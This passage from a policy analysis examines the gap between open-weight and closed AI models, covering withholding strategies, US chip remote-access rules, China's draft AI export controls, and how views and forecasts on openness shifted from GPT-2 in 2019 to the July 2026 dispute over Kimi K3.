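A head start helps only if defenders finish before attackers find a substitute. Commey assumes that selected defenders need about five months on average. If attackers need about a year to find a substitute, defenders with a 1.72-year head start finish first 72% of the time. If attackers need only three months, that chance falls to 38%, and a longer head start hardly improves it.

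The model is least reliable when the expected rival is an open developer. In the model, opportunistic misuse stays at 4% of the level it would reach with unrestricted weights for as long as the company withholds its own. That is reasonable if attackers get substitutes by theft. But if a rival publishes an equivalent, opportunists can download it too, so the model overstates how much misuse withholding prevents. Withholding then delays everyone by about the same few months, and the main issue is whether defenders use that time.

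### Where use goes after a restriction

Gomes argues against restriction on different grounds, saying it may move risky use to places where fewer people can see it. If governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western rules. Tech Policy Press similarly warns that broad export controls could make it harder to see where models go.

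Banning a hosted model reduces misuse only if the ban makes more people give up than the host was already stopping. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse the model and the host stops 450 of them. If the government then bans the service, and 400 people give up while the other 600 find an unsupervised copy, the number of people misusing the model rises from 550 to 600.

The argument is therefore strongest for restrictions on hosted models, including open models that a cloud company runs for its customers. It is weaker for restrictions on downloads, because models running on people's own machines were already unmonitored.

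Gomes's evidence is suggestive but indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. These findings show that people evade chip controls and office rules, but they don't measure how many would give up if open weights became hard to get.

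### The American chip rule

Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they couldn't import. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls presents the rule as a way to stop these developers getting round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

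Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 760 H100s, counted across data centres that work as one. The H800s DeepSeek used have the same rating as H100s, so a Chinese company just below the limit could repeat V3's final training run in about five months. Larger runs would take too long to be practical. The limit also leaves room for serving models. Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, which would use about a twelfth of the limit if they were H100s.

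The rule can therefore slow the training of future Chinese models and delay the release of open ones. It can't affect published weights or training on Chinese-made chips inside China, and it does little against distillation, which American agencies accuse several Chinese companies of using. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, about as long as the current lag.

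The rule's effect on the balance of power is less obvious. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters. A Malaysian company that wants its own chips to run an open model now needs a licence, while an American cloud company in Malaysia may not. This gives the Malaysian company a reason to rent from the American one. The rule also formally abolished an earlier control on exports of some model weights, so Washington is relying more on hardware controls.

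### Beijing's draft controls

China's draft of October 16 would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, reports that the government would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), the controls also target the highest-ranked general models.

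AsiaOne reports that the draft exempts access through websites, apps and other hosted services, as well as technology already public through open releases or academic papers. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Beijing could thus slow or stop the next release of weights, but not the use of weights already abroad. If it offered a new model to foreigners only as a hosted service, they could use the model but would depend on China for access, which it could later withdraw.

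It is unclear how strictly Beijing would use these powers. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) describes a conflict between Beijing's desire to spread Chinese models and its desire to control what they can do. In July, officials discussed options as strict as barring public release with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. But the Jamestown Foundation notes that open weights hedge against American chip bans, so the November rule gives Beijing another reason to keep weights open. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* sees the draft as a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the draft as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

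If Beijing stopped new releases, the open frontier would stay at Kimi K3.1 Pro until an open model from outside China overtook it. If American developers kept to the six-month lag of Amazon's Ergo, one of them would match Kimi K3.1 Pro around the end of February 2027. The lag at release would then settle at about six months instead of two or three. The lag would be longer if American developers had been learning a lot from Chinese releases, or if Washington also banned open weights, which people there debated in July.

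## How assumptions about openness changed, 2019 to 2026

People have changed their minds about openness several times since 2019, sometimes because a new model proved them wrong and sometimes to protect a business or a national lead. In July 2025, for example, the White House was encouraging American companies to publish their models' weights, but a year later its officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models' weights.

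### 2019 to 2022: OpenAI holds back and others copy

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt. The company worried about fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November. OpenAI called this a staged release and expected the months between stages to give researchers time to study the risks before anyone else had an equally good model.

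In August 2019, about six months after OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of it. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's original took about $43,000 to train. The copy was therefore no cheaper than the original, but training such a model was cheap for everybody. Gokaslan and Cohen argued that a delay wouldn't stop anyone with money and bad intentions.

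The staged release produced some information. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next-largest version, so the final increase in size added little. When OpenAI published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The company may have exaggerated the danger, as sceptics concluded, or the delay may have reduced a real danger.

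OpenAI didn't publish the weights of GPT-3. In June 2020 it began offering the model as a service instead. OpenAI gave one safety reason for this, which was that it could respond to misuse more easily. Its two other reasons were that the income would pay for research and that few outsiders could run such a large model.

Copying GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, took longer. EleutherAI, then a group of volunteers, published a model with 6 billion parameters in June 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. Meta shared an equivalent 23 months after GPT-3, but only with researchers who applied. In July 2022 a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers published BLOOM, a model about the size of GPT-3 that anyone could download. A company that kept its best model closed in 2022 could reasonably expect open copies to take about two years.

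### 2023 and 2024: three incompatible expectations

In early 2023 the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked. (Grogan describes this as a public release, but Meta had intended the weights only for approved researchers.) Researchers at Stanford then fine-tuned the smallest version on an OpenAI model's answers for less than $600. In their short blind comparison, it did about as well as the OpenAI model.

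That May, SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer called "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". A moat is a lasting advantage over competitors. The engineer thought hobbyists were doing with $100 what Google struggled to do with $10 million, and doubted that customers would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. Free models did get close, but customers kept paying for restricted ones. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) cites reports from spring 2026 that put annualised revenue at more than $25 billion for OpenAI and $19–20 billion for Anthropic.

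After the leak, Meta released its next model, Llama 2, openly in July 2023, with a licence that let most companies use it commercially. Cloutier and colleagues call it the first open model to approach the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B followed on July 23, 2024. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models and didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's. He expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from 2025.

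According to Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI barely addressed open models, except to include them in its requirement that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations be tested before release. The order also led to a study by NTIA, published in July 2024. The agency considered restricting weights, promoting openness, and monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond quickly. It recommended monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time". NTIA thought models were changing too fast for a firmer conclusion. A submission from Johns Hopkins University also opposed immediate export controls, but recommended that the government have them ready because of the danger from models capable in biology.

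In June 2024, Aschenbrenner forecast that open models would fall well behind. Within the same eight weeks, another well-informed person predicted that they would lead, and a government agency declined to make a prediction.

### 2025: OpenAI and Meta change places

DeepSeek-R1 contradicted both predictions in January 2025, because an open model had nearly caught up with closed ones and Meta hadn't made it. Within two weeks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing course wasn't the top priority.

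The Trump administration changed the official position too. The Biden administration's last export rules would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. Gomes recounts that the Commerce Department began withdrawing them in May 2025. Under the White House's AI Action Plan, released that July, the government was to create a supportive environment for open models while leaving release decisions to developers. The main reason given was that American open models could become the standard for businesses and researchers around the world. The plan dealt mostly with whose models other countries would use, rather than NTIA's earlier question of whether open release was safe.

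In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In 2019 it had released successively larger versions of GPT-2 and observed the effects, but it ran worst-case tests on gpt-oss before releasing it. OpenAI still kept its strongest models closed.

Meta moved away from openness. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and in July Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Digital Applied's *Open-Weight Model Q3 2026 Projection* (2026) describes a turn to a closed line of models called Muse. Safety may have played a part, but Meta's commercial case for openness had also weakened, because its free models had helped competitors get started. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that many Chinese developers had started by building on Llama. By late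 2025, Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 40% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, according to a post quoted in *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*.

### The dispute of July 2026

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) recalls that in May 2026 Dario Amodei still put China six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that such estimates reassured American leaders and policymakers. On July 16 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of blind coding tests, and promised to publish the weights on July 27. In response, Lambert estimated the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from the six to nine that people had been debating.

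US officials reacted before the weights were released. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models held to the same standards as American ones, although the government did not yet have detailed safety standards for American models. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his agency saw Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. Officials also considered sanctions on the developers they accused of distillation.

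The best argument for restrictions is economic. If the accusations are true, Chinese companies used American models to build comparable ones cheaply, then undercut the companies that had paid for the original research. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" (quoted in Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*), presumably because free models reduce the income that pays for the next frontier model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* counters that bans weaken the incentive to innovate, and notes that punitive American tariffs on Chinese electric cars have raised prices.

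On July 24 more than 270 companies and other organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting open weights. The signatories admitted that nobody can control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argued that closed models can also be breached, or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that defenders need models about as capable as the advanced AI that attackers will use whatever the rules are. Their strongest point is that a company that runs its own model keeps it even if a supplier raises prices or switches its models off, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. Cost matters as well, and Mozilla's technology chief compared using frontier AI for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods".

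Some people without a product to sell agreed with the signatories. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

Anthropic didn't sign. In his July 27 reply, published by Anthropic, Amodei says the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, a danger that doesn't depend on whether the models are open. His second fear is misuse and misalignment, where he thinks open models may well be riskier. But he argues that forbidding legitimate American businesses to use Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals. He would keep advanced chips from China, crack down on large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

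Amodei disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders. He argued that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions, while the signatories preferred protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This was their main disagreement, since both sides opposed a ban and wanted targeted action against unlawful copying.

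Neither side explained what should happen to an open model that turns out to be dangerous. Under the letter's approach, nobody can recall the weights once the harm has happened. Amodei's approach would presumably block publication of a model that fails a mandatory test, which amounts to a ban on that model. *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls Anthropic's position ambiguous for this reason. The company praises open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei answers that new training methods might make open models safer.

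Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on the same day as Amodei's reply. Caixin Global's *Moonshot Open-Sources Kimi K3 as US-China AI Tensions Intensify* (2026) lists the company's reasons as lower barriers, faster innovation and more privacy for users. By December, Washington had tightened limits on Chinese companies' access to chips abroad, which is closer to Amodei's first proposal than to a ban on models. Amazon, which had signed the letter, released Ergo's weights on December 1, giving the United States a stronger open-weight model of its own, though one about six months behind.

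### How the estimates and forecasts held up

Part of the drop sometimes described in open models' lag, from a year in 2024 to three months in 2026, comes from comparing figures produced by different methods. In November 2024 TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that the best open models were about a year behind, and that Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, because its score matched that of a closed model from May 2024.

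Studies that use one method throughout also disagree about how the lag has changed. A chart by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a single index and shows the lag peaking near ten months in December 2024, then falling to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025. It puts open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's newer index gave a lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Open models clearly didn't fade, but it is much less clear that the lag has kept shrinking since early 2025.

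| Forecast | Date | What was expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2 | February 2019 | Staged release would give people time to prepare | Others copied the model in six months; OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse |
| "No moat" memo | May 2023 | Customers wouldn't pay once free models were about as good | Free models came close, but customers kept paying |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Open models would fall much further behind | Wrong so far; the lag is a few months |
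| Zuckerberg | July 2024 | Llama would be the most advanced model from 2025 | Wrong; Meta turned to closed models |
| State of AI Report | 2024 | An open model would beat OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests | Right; DeepSeek-R1 did so on several in January 2025 |
| Amodei | May 2026 | China was 6–12 months behind in dangerous hacking | Somewhat too long; AISI measured 4–7 months for open models in July |
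| Doubleword | Mid-2026 | The lag would reach zero around December 3, 2026 | Wrong; it was 93 days on that date |
| Alexander | August 2026 | Governments would ban open weights after a first AI-assisted disaster | Too early to tell |

Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) made its forecast by extending a straight line through past lags on one benchmark. The company warned that a single benchmark doesn't give the whole picture.

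The verdict on Aschenbrenner is the most contested. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* marks his forecast about open models as the essay's one clear miss. A defender could say that the best models are still closed. FutureSearch notes that no open-weight model has ever held first place outright on the broad indices, and one commenter argued that investors wouldn't be putting so much money into the leading companies if they had no lasting advantage. The scorecard's author replied that a company can be first without keeping its abilities scarce, and that locking down the laboratories only delays rivals if they can download something nearly as good a few months later. The author would reopen the question if open models lagged by more than about 18 months for two generations in a row.

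### Evidence and self-interest

What people learned before they changed position is a rough guide to why they changed. By that measure, Lambert's revision in July 2026 was a response to evidence, because Kimi K3 had provided new information about the gap. So was OpenAI's decision to release the full GPT-2, which followed nine months in which OpenAI found little misuse and others published a copy.

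OpenAI's signature on the July letter is harder to explain that way. On July 22 Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as jointly warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first, but did so over the following weekend. Nobody had published important new evidence about the risks in those few days, so public pressure probably mattered more than research. The reversal was smaller than it looks, since OpenAI's spokesperson had already said that Chinese progress was no argument against openness.

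Many of the signatories also had money at stake. A commentator in Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) didn't believe their stated motives. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers, and many of the smaller companies build products on free models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect companies like his from competition, though he denied that this was his goal. These financial interests don't make the arguments wrong; Nvidia's, for example, don't weaken a hospital's reasons for wanting to control its own model.

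National interest explains much of the American government's change between 2025 and 2026. The Action Plan supported open models as a way to spread American technology, and the officials who considered restrictions a year later objected mostly to Chinese models and how their developers had made them. State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* includes a prediction that a major company would go back to publishing frontier models to win the administration's favour. Beijing supports open weights partly as a hedge against American chip bans, and the Jamestown Foundation says open models also give Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their chips for.

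Some of the most vocal participants didn't change their minds. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, took Kimi K3 as a reason to regulate AI less. Amodei took it as a reason for tighter chip controls. Each had wanted his policy for years.

### What scenario writers have revised

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has revised its picture of the race more than its treatment of open models. In the story, OpenBrain's competitors were three to nine months behind. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026, put the top American companies within about two months of each other. It didn't grade any predictions about open models, which the story had barely mentioned.

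AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation instead of a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. hardlyworking1's *Executive summary* describes a joint system called "Total Research Transparency", in which all frontier companies must open-source their algorithms and provide access to their models. Publishing the algorithms would lower the replication cost, although it would not release the weights, and anyone using the algorithms would still need a lot of chips. Dickson's point about slowdowns applies more strongly to a ten-year delay than to one of a few months. Such a plan would depend heavily on governments keeping control of the chips.

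Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, recalls in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he assumed that anyone who got hold of an advanced AI's algorithms could become a frontier developer. He is now neutral because improving a model takes enormous computing power. He estimates that open models lag closed ones by about six months, and thinks that if the closed models are aligned, that is enough time to warn people and prepare.

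On misuse, Alexander would wait until after the first serious attack with an open model to campaign for a ban on open weights. He expects that attack to do limited damage but cause a panic that leads governments to ban them. He thinks campaigning earlier would use up political influence and fail. He admits that bioterrorism is so rare that there might be no small attack before a catastrophic one. Still, his prediction suggests a scenario that most scenario sets lack, in which openness is normal until an incident abruptly ends it.

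Other scenario writers have changed their assumptions more. The Centre for Future Generations, which added an ending with more developers after DeepSeek's success, also published *Beyond the Binary* on how to release open models safely. The British government's 2026 scenarios use the gap between open and closed models as one of their axes. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a scenario analysis of Chinese AI policy, discusses three futures, in which Beijing lets developers publish what they like, sets up something like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, or nationalises the industry. It also discusses whether the Chinese government has any way to catch a dangerous model before its developer publishes the weights. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing is moving towards a tiered system, and the draft export controls of October fit that description. Developers could release basic models freely, frontier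 models would need a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China.
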